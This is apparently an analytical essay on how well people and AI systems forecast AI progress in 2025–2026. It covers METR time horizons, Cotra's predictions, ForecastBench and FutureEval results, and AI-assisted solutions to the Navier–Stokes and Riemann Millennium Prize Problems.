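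Another difficulty is that multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 of the tasks and 26 AI models, and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models covered most of the easier range between March 2023, when GPT-4 was at 4 minutes, and December 2024, when o1 was at 40 minutes. Some of the growth in those years therefore comes from using task length as the measure of progress. This doesn't explain the later growth, which makes the recent speed more impressive.

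### Cotra's predictions for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra published forecasts for the end of the year. Her median forecast for the 50% time horizon was 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would fall between about 15 and 40 hours. The record was then 4 hours 49 minutes. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, and continuing that trend would give somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She added a few hours because recent models seemed to be improving faster.

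In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least once and METR had few tasks left that it couldn't do. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. Cotra also thought the exact number was unreliable, but she no longer found it plausible that AI would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months. In early March she wrote on Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her new guess was over 100 hours. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also reported that coding agents had improved faster than the project expected.

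If November's working week means about 40 hours, her first median was too low and her revision has so far been too high. Applying the tenfold increase in *METR Time Horizons* to the January record gives 48 hours, which is closer to 40 than either of her forecasts, though that analysis predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027.

Her forecast of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale, was also too low. The record in January was 154 and was rising by 15.5 points a year. Epoch AI reported in its 11 November newsletter that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested the two models at the top of the index on tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and neither met the standard for an employee.

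She forecast that December's annualized revenue would be $110 billion. She called this roughly a fivefold increase, but it is only 3.6 times her $30.5 billion baseline, and a fivefold increase would be about $150 billion. The mistake may be in her multiplication rather than her baseline, which had been wrong the year before.

She also named five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of 2026, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. She scored these forecasts in August on Planned Obsolescence (2026) and had two AI models do much of the checking.

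| Field | Easier task (80%) | Status in August | Harder task (20%) | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent 4-minute film | Close | Make a festival-quality film of over 10 minutes | Not done |
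| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent long text game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper for a top journal from scratch | Arguable |

AI systems had proved new theorems by then, but readers told her that the systems couldn't explain the results well enough to write the paper alone. She considered the prediction beaten "in spirit".

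Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities may still prove well calibrated. If AI manages the short film by December, and the visual novel and the mathematics paper both count, AI will have completed four or five of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones, which is almost exactly what her probabilities of 80% for the easier tasks and 20% for the harder ones imply. She also cautioned that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

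### When the trend changes speed

A short lead time limits the damage from a wrong growth rate. Suppose a quantity doubles every 3.6 months and a forecaster assumes seven months. The forecast will be too low by a factor of 1.3 after three months, 3.1 after a year and 29 after three years. An outdated baseline, however, throws the forecast off by the same factor at every lead time. It therefore matters most for short forecasts, where other errors have had little time to grow, and it is the easiest error to fix.

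This is why the 2025 crowd could forecast benchmarks well with fairly crude reasoning, and why trend extrapolation was competitive in the XPT. Both depend on progress continuing at its past rate. That rate didn't continue at Anthropic, where the faster pace that METR estimated began around October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Cotra's January forecasts drew mostly on data from before the change or just after it.

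A forecaster who sees two or three points above an old trend line has to decide whether the trend has changed or the points are noise. More data would settle the question, but each new model takes months to arrive, and waiting uses up much of a one-year forecast's lead time. Cotra's adjustment from just under 20 hours to 24 was a sensible compromise between the two readings, but it was too small.

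Traders who forecast a little later did better. In March 2026, the median forecast on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* was just under four months, close to November's 3.6, and traders put only a 5% chance on anything above seven. LEAP's medians, a month or two later, implied about seven. The comparison is loose, since the Manifold question concerns a line fitted through many models rather than one year's growth in the 80% horizon. But the traders chose to bet on this chart and had presumably followed it, while LEAP's panelists answered it among many other questions. The Manifold market copies a question from AI Digest's survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January and won't resolve until the end of December.

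### Shared beliefs

The AI Futures Project notes that the 2025 crowd was about right on benchmarks and expected human-level machines by 2030, which would "naively" suggest that the world is on track for 2030. The caveat is warranted, because Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference in benchmark accuracy between respondents who expected such machines by 2030 and those who expected them later. The second group's predictions were slightly better (p = 0.39). If both groups predict the scores equally well, we can't use the scores to judge which group is right about 2030. Someone can expect benchmarks to rise quickly and still expect human-level machines to take decades, if they think benchmarks measure the easy part.

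The crowd wasn't simply enthusiastic, since it underestimated revenue by half. On RE-Bench, respondents in the middle of the range were right for a good reason, because they mostly extended past rates of improvement. On FrontierMath, the median was right because two errors cancelled. The AI Futures Project's own staff ranked 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They gained most on Cybench, where they expected more change than the crowd, and on public concern, where they expected less. They lost most on SWE-bench and RE-Bench, where they expected too much progress.

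Forecasters' shared beliefs matter more when nobody can score their forecasts soon. After METR's report on Anthropic in November 2026, several prominent forecasters became much more alarmed, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, wrote that an intelligence explosion would probably come in 2027. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that these people belong to a small community (Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, whom it also quotes) and that many of their premises are still disputed. They were also all reacting to one report, from which Anthropic had removed the most important evidence, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself. Cotra has asked for more and better evidence.

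## When AI would match the best human forecasters

The superforecasters on the LEAP panel have also forecast when AI would overtake superforecasters. They had more evidence than for most AI milestones, because the Forecasting Research Institute had been scoring AI systems against people since 2024 and publishing the trend.

### How ForecastBench works

The institute's test, ForecastBench, uses only questions about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in a model's training data. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes a round of 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program writes from public data series, such as whether riots in the Philippines will exceed their recent average. The other half, which count equally, are "market" questions from forecasting sites like Metaculus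 and Polymarket, such as whether a human will step on Mars by 2030.

The human comparison group answered once. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, an independent reanalysis, counts 39 superforecasters, who all gave their forecasts on 21 July 2024. Today's AI systems answer different questions, so the institute adjusts each Brier score for difficulty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula:

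adjusted score = Brier score − γ + γ̄

Here γ is the question's estimated difficulty and γ̄ is the average difficulty. For a market question, γ is the market price's Brier score. Suppose γ̄ is 0.08. A forecaster who scores 0.25 on a question where the market scored 0.20 gets an adjusted score of 0.13. One who scores 0.05 on an easy question where the market scored 0.01 gets almost the same adjusted score, 0.12.

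The comparison favors AI systems because they keep improving while the human score stays at its 2024 level. It also favors humans, because a single AI system has to match the median forecast of 39 people, which is usually more accurate than any one person's.

### The forecasts

In October 2025, the best model, GPT-4.5, had an adjusted score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The best model scores had been improving by about 0.016 a year. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger extrapolated this trend linearly and projected parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In an early 2026 update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds kept the November date and projected parity in June for dataset questions and August for market questions. The overall date is later than both because different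 models had led on the two question types, and matching superforecasters overall requires one system that is good at both.

Metaculus separately compares AI forecasting programs ("bots") with its Pro Forecasters, a group of its most accurate users, in FutureEval. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI models would pass these professionals by mid-2027. In July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* also allowed for the software that developers build around a model, and predicted that AI would match the professionals in about six months.

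| Forecast | Published | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute's straight line | October 2025 | Match superforecasters on ForecastBench | November 2026 |
| LEAP superforecasters | February 2026 | Beat superforecasters on ForecastBench | 2028 |
| LEAP experts | February 2026 | The same | 2030 |
| LEAP public | February 2026 | The same | 2033 |
| Metaculus' straight line | February 2026 | Pass Metaculus' professionals | Mid-2027 |
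| Astral Codex Ten | July 2026 | Match top professionals | About January 2027 |

The LEAP medians come from the panel's fifth survey. The institute's blog post about the survey called superforecasters "the most bullish" group on automated forecasting. Good Judgment, which has a stake because it sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. It pointed out that the full report was more cautious than the post. Many respondents gave an early date because they thought the test favoured AI. They reasoned that the human score was frozen, that many questions rewarded access to data, and that with new systems entering every two weeks, one would eventually beat the human score by luck.

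This is a fair complaint about how people would read the headline, but it doesn't change the forecast. Someone who thinks a test is easy for AI should expect AI to pass it soon, and the superforecasters had taken these flaws into account when they forecast 2028.

### Parity in July

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. AI had matched them on dataset questions in May, and a system from Cassi AI had passed them on market questions at the end of June. The one-sided p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, so a gap that size would be unremarkable if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The p-value for Google DeepMind's system was 0.14, which is stronger evidence that the superforecasters were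 more accurate.

The straight-line forecast was therefore about four months late, and the actual date fell well inside its interval. The line was based on models with simple prompts and no access to news, while the systems that reached parity came from outside teams. Cassi's system searches for up-to-date information, combines forecasts from several models, and has another model check the reasoning. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by Metaculus, estimates that good software of this kind improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models, which is enough to explain the error.

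LEAP's dates look much too late, though the panel's milestone required AI to beat a score, which is stricter than a statistical tie. In July, the superforecasters' median still ranked first in the overall table. But the panel had probably seen, or could have seen, a published trend that pointed to 2026.

Good Judgment replied in *Not So Fast* that the 2024 superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas its own teams discuss and revise their forecasts. That is a good reason to doubt that AI has matched superforecasters at their best. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

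### A cup and a closer match

On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times. Jeffrey Liang had spent less than 150 hours developing the winner. Hundreds of people and programs entered, but they weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. The scoring also rewarded staying accurate for as long as possible, which suits a program that can revise its forecasts at any hour. De Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. A year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

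FutureEval is a stricter test because ten professionals and the bots answer the same questions at about the same time, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combines each side's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. It then scores the bots relative to the professionals on a logarithmic scale, where zero means equal accuracy.

| Season | Score of the bot team |
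|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means giving the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and −0.26 means about 0.3% less. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap. That implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the true difference could easily be six points in either direction. The professionals won the season, but the gap is too uncertain to show which side is better.

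The bots had nearly caught up with professional forecasters several months before most people knew. The spring tournament closed to new questions in April, but Metaculus didn't publish its analysis, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), until 2 September. In July, Good Judgment was still citing the professionals' large lead in earlier seasons, and Astral Codex Ten was forecasting parity for the winter. As with AlphaGo and the virology test, people were predicting something that had already largely happened.

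A question such as "Will AI match the best human forecasters by the end of 2026?" could resolve either way, depending on the comparison used. ForecastBench compares a single AI system with a two-year-old human median on different questions. The cup also counts a single system, but compares it with the people who chose to enter. FutureEval compares a team of ten bots with ten current professionals on about a hundred shared questions. The professionals did better when compared individually, with nine of the ten beating every bot in spring and four doing so in summer.

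### How much of the skill is the market's

On ForecastBench's market questions, both the AI systems and the superforecasters could see a recent market price. GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices, so it was mostly copying them. Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

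Without the market price, the institute's own simply prompted models did barely better on market questions than always answering 50%. ForecastBench now reports a "Brier Index", 100 × (1 − √Brier score), which gives 50 to a forecaster who always says 50% and 100 to a perfect one. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price exactly would have scored about 71. They couldn't search for news, so better-equipped systems should lose less accuracy without the price. But a question about a new domain often has no active market, and nobody has published the same comparison for the leading systems.

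Some evidence suggests that AI can improve on prediction market prices. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch bets on Kalshi where its AI disagrees with the market, and that the company's $100,000 portfolio had grown by 6% since June. But this is only one portfolio over one summer, and companies with losing portfolios have less reason to talk to journalists.

### Ten bots against 274

A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08 against the professionals, much worse than the −0.26 scored by a team of the ten best bots.

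Metaculus picked the ten bots by their scores on questions that the professionals didn't answer. Past accuracy therefore identified better bots, and the ten bots' advantage on the shared questions can't come from choosing the winners after seeing the results.

The larger group could still have done better if the weaker bots had made different mistakes. Suppose ten good bots each have an error variance of 1, the other 264 have a variance of 2, and any two bots' errors have a correlation of 0.7. By the formula σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n), the average of the ten has a variance of 0.73 and the average of the 264 has 1.40. With no correlation, the ten would have 0.10 and the 264 would have less than 0.01, so the larger group would be much more accurate. The full field's poor result therefore suggests that the weaker bots shared many of their errors, though part of the result may come from how Metaculus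 combines numerical answers. It averages the bots' probability distributions, and an average of many poor distributions can be very wide.

Bots should be expected to share errors, because many run on the same few models and get their news from the same services. In the spring tournament, Metaculus ran 62 of the 173 bots, and almost all of its bots used the same prompt, with an instruction to give extra weight to the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This advice is sensible for most questions, but the same habit led the XPT superforecasters to underestimate benchmark scores, and any bot that follows it will tend to make the same error on questions about AI.

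In the spring results, adding bots to a team soon stopped improving accuracy. The best bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten scored around −2. Accuracy fell as teams grew beyond ten bots and levelled off at about fifty. The four-bot team scored best, but the differences among small teams were within the noise.

A somewhat weaker forecaster can improve a team if it is wrong on different questions from the others, a benefit that picking the top ten by score ignores. Developers therefore look for models that make different mistakes. The maker of nostreambot, the best open-source bot in spring, included xAI's Grok because its errors had a low correlation with those of the other models. For the same reason, Mantic, a forecasting company, tried a team of four models from three developers, including one that Mantic had trained further.

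### Questions without precedent

Most of the evidence for AI's forecasting skill comes from questions with plenty of precedent. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a market probability within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so their outcomes already look nearly certain. AI is one of 17 subject categories in FutureEval, so the roughly 100 shared questions probably include only a handful about it. The tournament's questions also resolve within months.

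De Neufville thinks AI's great advantage is that it can ground nearly every part of a forecast in historical base rates and detailed analysis that would take a person a week. For a question about Ethiopia, for example, Preseen's program read election results in Amharic. Much of that advantage disappears on a question about an unprecedented milestone, because there are few relevant cases to look up. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment similarly calls machines "backward looking by definition" where data is sparse. But people have also done badly on such questions, so the lack of precedents suggests a smaller advantage for AI and doesn't show that humans would forecast better.

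There is little direct evidence, and it is discouraging. According to Astral Codex Ten, the institute tested AI systems about a year ago on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and one model gave a very low chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came in November. The agreement between human and AI forecasters added little evidence, because AI systems learn from human writing and often use the same markets.

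Astral Codex Ten describes two explanations for repeated underestimates of AI progress. The underestimates may be correlated and amount to one run of bad luck. Alternatively, the usual method of adjusting slightly from a base rate may fail for AI, where a general theory of how AI improves with scale would do better.

Simply asking an AI forecaster to reason from such a theory doesn't seem to work. The institute's researchers told Astral Codex Ten that they would expect a program prompted to assume fast progress to raise all its estimates about AI without working out what that assumption implies for each question.

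## The Millennium Prize Problems and the Riemann hypothesis

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven mathematical problems. By 2003 Grigori Perelman had solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture. The other six were still open at the start of 2026, and then AI systems solved or helped to solve two of them within eleven weeks. This domain was very new to forecasters, who had only one human success in more than a century to go on and no series of AI scores to extend.

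According to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*, Clay awards a prize only after a qualifying outlet has published the solution, mathematicians have generally accepted it, and at least two years have passed since publication. Clay awarded Perelman a prize in 2010. Many of the forecasts below depend on these rules as well as on what AI can do.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

LEAP asked its panel about the prize problems in August and September 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving one, or substantially assisting in a solution, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Superforecasters gave nearly the same median for 2030, at 20.5% against the experts' 20.4%. The experts disagreed widely about 2030, with a quarter of them giving at least 50% and another quarter giving 10% or less.

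The forecasters' written reasons explain some of this. Those with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the prize problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Those with low forecasts mostly ignored his statement or dismissed it as corporate talk. They argued that prize problems need new concepts and can take whole careers, unlike Olympiad problems, which can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques.

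Other forecasters answered differently worded questions. In *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* on Metaculus, isinlor (2020) asked only who or what would solve the next problem. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) also requires a peer-reviewed journal to publish the AI's work. Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* does not allow people to contribute mathematical insight, and a similar Manifold market, *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2035?*, runs five years longer. Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* covers a single problem. Kalshi traders could bet real money on when Clay would next award a prize, under rules given in Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?*.

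| Forecasters | Date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | August–September 2025 | AI solves a problem or substantially assists | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Manifold | Mid-2025 | AI solves one by itself | 31% before 2030 |
| Metaculus, isinlor's question | November 2025 | AI solves the next one | 38% |
| Metaculus, strict question | November 2025 | AI solves one independently | Median June 2035 |
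| Metaculus | November 2025 | Anyone settles the Riemann hypothesis | Median December 2059 |
| Manifold | Early 2026 | Anyone proves the Riemann hypothesis by 2028 | 25% |
| Manifold | Early 2026 | AI solves a prize problem | 50% before 2035 |
| Kalshi | Mid-2026 | Clay awards a prize | 3% before 2027, 13% before 2028, 38% before 2030 |

The two forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis are hard to reconcile. If the yearly chance stays constant, Manifold's 25% chance within about three years implies a median near 2033, which is 26 years earlier than the Metaculus median from a few months before. Only 16 people had traded in the Manifold market and 21 had answered on Metaculus, so neither forecast deserves much trust.

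The 182 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* were far more optimistic, collectively giving a 58% chance. The question had closed to new forecasts by January 2025, before AI reached gold level at the Olympiad. It also counted human solutions, but people had solved only one of the problems since the prizes were announced, so many of these forecasters must have expected help from AI.

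Low forecasts for shorter periods had been correct. On the Metaculus question *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, 75 people gave a 0.8% chance of a solution before July 2025. Traders on the Manifold market *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis* gave a 1% chance of a proof by the end of that year. Until 2026, anyone who gave such questions a probability near zero had an excellent score.

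### One solution in 500 problem-years

A trader on Manifold's *Will at least one of the remaining Millenium Problems be solved* estimated the chance of a solution before 2030 from the historical record. By the trader's count, the seven problems had been open for a combined 500 years, and people had solved one. That makes the rate 1/500 per problem per year. With six problems left and seven years to go, the chance is

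6 × 7 / 500 = 8.4%

which the trader gave as 9%. (The starting dates in the same comment add up to nearly 700 years, which would make it about 6%.) The market price was 47%, so other traders evidently didn't find the calculation persuasive.

The estimate would be shaky even if mathematics never changed, because a single solution can't establish a rate. At the 95% level, one solution in 500 problem-years is compatible with a chance before 2030 of anywhere from 0.2% to 37%. The estimate also depends on the starting date. Counting only from 2000, when Clay chose the problems, gives one solution in about 140 problem-years and a 26% chance before 2030.

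The assumption that the rate would stay constant was wrong. From January to 20 November 2026, the six problems were open for a total of about five problem-years, and AI systems helped solve two of them. That is about 0.4 solutions per problem-year, nearly 200 times the trader's rate. At the trader's rate, a calendar year with two or more solutions would occur about once in 14,000 years.

Problem-years count only calendar time, so they are a poor measure of effort, which solutions presumably depend on. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran around 10,000 AI agents for its Navier–Stokes solution and had an answer within 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, that is about 880,000 agent-hours, or a century of nonstop work by one agent, though an agent's hour isn't worth a mathematician's hour.

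Other traders had seen the problem. One replied that the same reasoning would rule out a new iPhone next year, since humans have existed for 350,000 years and have made only a dozen models. Another revised the estimate, starting from 12–13% without AI and assuming a 75% chance that AI would roughly triple mathematicians' productivity. This trader got about 34% and suspected it was still too low. The correction was sensible, but it assumed far too small a gain in productivity.

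LEAP's experts also expected gradual change. Their median forecasts together imply a 4–5% chance of a solution in any year up to 2030, and about 7% a year in the 2030s. These rates are several times the historical rate of roughly 1% a year for all six problems combined, but the experts expected hardly any further acceleration once AI had raised the rate.

### Two solutions in eleven weeks

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the prize problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a proof that smoothness can break down in finite time, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Three days later, the Clay Mathematics Institute called the problem "apparently" settled.

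The Riemann hypothesis describes where the zeta function equals zero, and it implies a limit on how far the count of prime numbers can stray from a standard formula. Among the first trillion whole numbers, the formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes and is off by 38,262. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) uses this example to explain what the hypothesis guarantees for numbers too large to check.

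Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper, because the prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day, according to Hindustan Times.

Just before the announcement, Metaculus users' forecast date for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis was near 2035, down from the 2040s as recently as July, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. Superforecasters interviewed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another prize problem by the end of the year, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.81.

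Claude's own forecast was worse. When asked for the chance that a particular effort to prove the hypothesis would succeed within 40 days, Claude answered 0.05% and described anything above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated. Even the Metaculus crowd was nearly twenty times as optimistic, since its median of 2035 implies just under 1% for a 40-day window at a steady rate, though it was forecasting success by anyone.

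Claude later reviewed its mistakes and said the largest was failing to treat the question as evidence that a proof might already exist. People rarely ask about a 40-day window for a problem from 1859 without a reason.

In December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet the mathematician Daniel Litt, at even odds, that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would appear by the end of 2026. Schwartz won $200 with 41 days to spare. Even odds were generous to Litt, and Mowshowitz thinks Litt could easily have hedged the bet. In March 2025 Litt had joked about people who expect AI to prove the hypothesis in 2026 but don't expect Apple to deliver a better Siri until 2027.

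The closest date came from a user called Myk, who posted a story in July 2026 in which the Riemann hypothesis is resolved on 21 November 2026, the day the Lean experts confirmed the proof. The same story has "Goedel" falling in February 2027. Many people post such dates, and readers remember this one because it came true.

### Old forecasts and small crowds

Some of the delay in Metaculus' date came from users who had stopped updating. Weighting recent forecasts more heavily helps only if enough users return. With the e^√n weights described earlier, the newest four of 21 forecasts carry 44% of the total weight. If four users had moved their date to 2027 after the Navier–Stokes solution and the other 17 had not updated, the published median would still have been one of the old dates.

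Mowshowitz accepts that outdated forecasts made the crowd's expected date look later than it was. He guesses that the real date was somewhat earlier than 2035 but nowhere near 2026. The superforecasters' 10% forecast supports his guess. They were asked about an *additional* problem, so they presumably answered after the Navier–Stokes solution, and most of them still didn't expect another solution that year.

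The forecasts were volatile because few people made them. On the strict Metaculus question, the median was December 2033 in early 2025, with 14 forecasters. It moved to December 2035 with 17 forecasters, then to June 2035 with 20. Over that period AI went from a silver-level to a gold-level score at the Olympiad, yet the forecast date moved later, probably because of who happened to join. On Manifold's *Which Millenium Problems will be among the last 3 to be solved?*, ten traders gave Navier–Stokes only a 17% chance of being among the last three, which was a good forecast, but gave the Riemann hypothesis 58%.

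The Kalshi market was thin as well, with about 5,500 contracts traded in total. Octagon AI, a site that analyzes prediction markets, recorded the market's implied probability of a prize before 2028 as 40% in early February 2026 and 16% on 10 February. But a small crowd is as likely to be too early as too late, so small crowds can't explain why nearly all the forecast dates were too late.

Nor can the cost of tying up money until a distant deadline, because it tends to keep low prices too high. Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* stood at 3%. One commenter put the chance below one in 100,000 for the year, but didn't think it worth parking play money there for so long. If such people had bet, the price would have been lower still. (The commenter was right about the contract, since Anthropic published first, but badly wrong about how close AI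 was.)

Tied-up money also doesn't explain why Kalshi gave a 13% chance of a prize before 2028. Under Clay's two-year rule, somebody had to publish a solution by the end of 2025, and nobody had. A trader who bought "No" at 87 cents in mid-2026 stood to make 15% in a year and a half, much more than a bank would pay. Either traders hadn't read the rules or they thought Clay might waive them.

### Results along the way

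The Riemann proof followed several months of intermediate results. In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but had made progress on a related question. Mathematicians had previously shown that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros are where Riemann predicted, and Claude raised that lower bound to 67.2%.

Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the problem was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago." This was fair as a statement about the mathematics, because placing two thirds of the zeros on the critical line doesn't settle the rest. But a forecaster also needed to know how good AI had become at this kind of mathematics, and it had just broken a record in the subject as a by-product of a failed attempt at the problem.

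The same month, OpenAI published solutions to ten major open problems, all produced by an unreleased version of its Astra model. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI, who said that the company had tried other major problems without success, had solved no prize problems "(yet)", and hadn't spent much on each one. The computing for all ten would have cost roughly $2,000 at the prices of an existing OpenAI model. A failed $2,000 attempt is weak evidence of what a much larger attempt would achieve, and OpenAI made the larger attempt within weeks.

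The most relevant result came on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that mathematicians saw as a step towards the full hypothesis. Alpöge's timeline of his work with Claude begins with that announcement and ends on 16 November, so forecasters had about six weeks to update on the news.

Experts who knew about the October result were still astonished in November. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that quasi-Riemann had been a "colossal shock" and that the full proof was "several orders of magnitude more shocking". He thought the two proofs, at first glance, used completely different ingredients. The October result was therefore better evidence of AI's general ability than of a known route to the full proof, and a good forecaster could reasonably have stayed well below 50%.

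### Work that outsiders couldn't see

Both solutions came from models that the public couldn't use. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* says this of the Navier–Stokes agents, and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes OpenAI describing the model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". Semafor says the effort began on 28 August, while Axios says 1 September. In either case, outsiders couldn't learn about it until the announcement about a week later.

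Alpöge has said that the Riemann proof came together late on a Sunday night. He wrote to Anthropic's chief executive about announcing it and found that there was "a constraint to respect". Anthropic's shares began trading that Thursday, and he published on Friday. In the about four days before publication, anyone forecasting a Riemann proof was forecasting something that had already happened.

These delays are too short to explain the errors in forecasts from 2025, when neither proof existed. Secrecy about the strength of unreleased models lasted longer and probably harmed the forecasts more, as it had before the Go match and the Olympiad.

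Hassabis's statement was one of the few public clues to work inside the companies. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Reynolds interviewed Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP. Mayland gave AI a 40% chance by 2030, twice the panel's median, and said that Hassabis's remark was the largest single influence on his forecast. He had considered whether Hassabis was serious or exaggerating.

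The press later identified the problem Hassabis had in mind as Navier–Stokes. His year and a half ended in mid-2026, and OpenAI solved the problem in September. His statement was therefore roughly right about the date, though it named the wrong company.

A human proof may also have been in progress. According to Understanding AI, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a draft of about 900 pages with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. Masullo said the draft was far from ready. Most forecasters answering questions about any proof of the Riemann hypothesis, human or AI, wouldn't have known about it.

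### Solved, assisted, published, awarded

Everyone in the earlier table was forecasting roughly the same achievement, but the questions can still resolve differently.

| Condition | Navier–Stokes | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody has solved it | Yes | Yes |
| AI substantially assisted | Almost certainly | Almost certainly |
| AI worked independently | Disputable | Probably not |
| A peer-reviewed journal has published the proof | Pending | Pending |
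| Clay has awarded the prize | End of 2028 at the earliest | End of 2028 at the earliest |

LEAP's phrase "substantially assist" is the easiest to satisfy. Five mathematicians in the relevant field would have to agree that AI's contribution was original and important and that people probably couldn't have produced it without AI. But the problem must also be solved, which Mayland took to mean that the Clay Mathematics Institute had recognised the solution. He gave only 2% for 2027 because two years must pass after publication before Clay can do so, and he expected this forecast to improve his Brier score.

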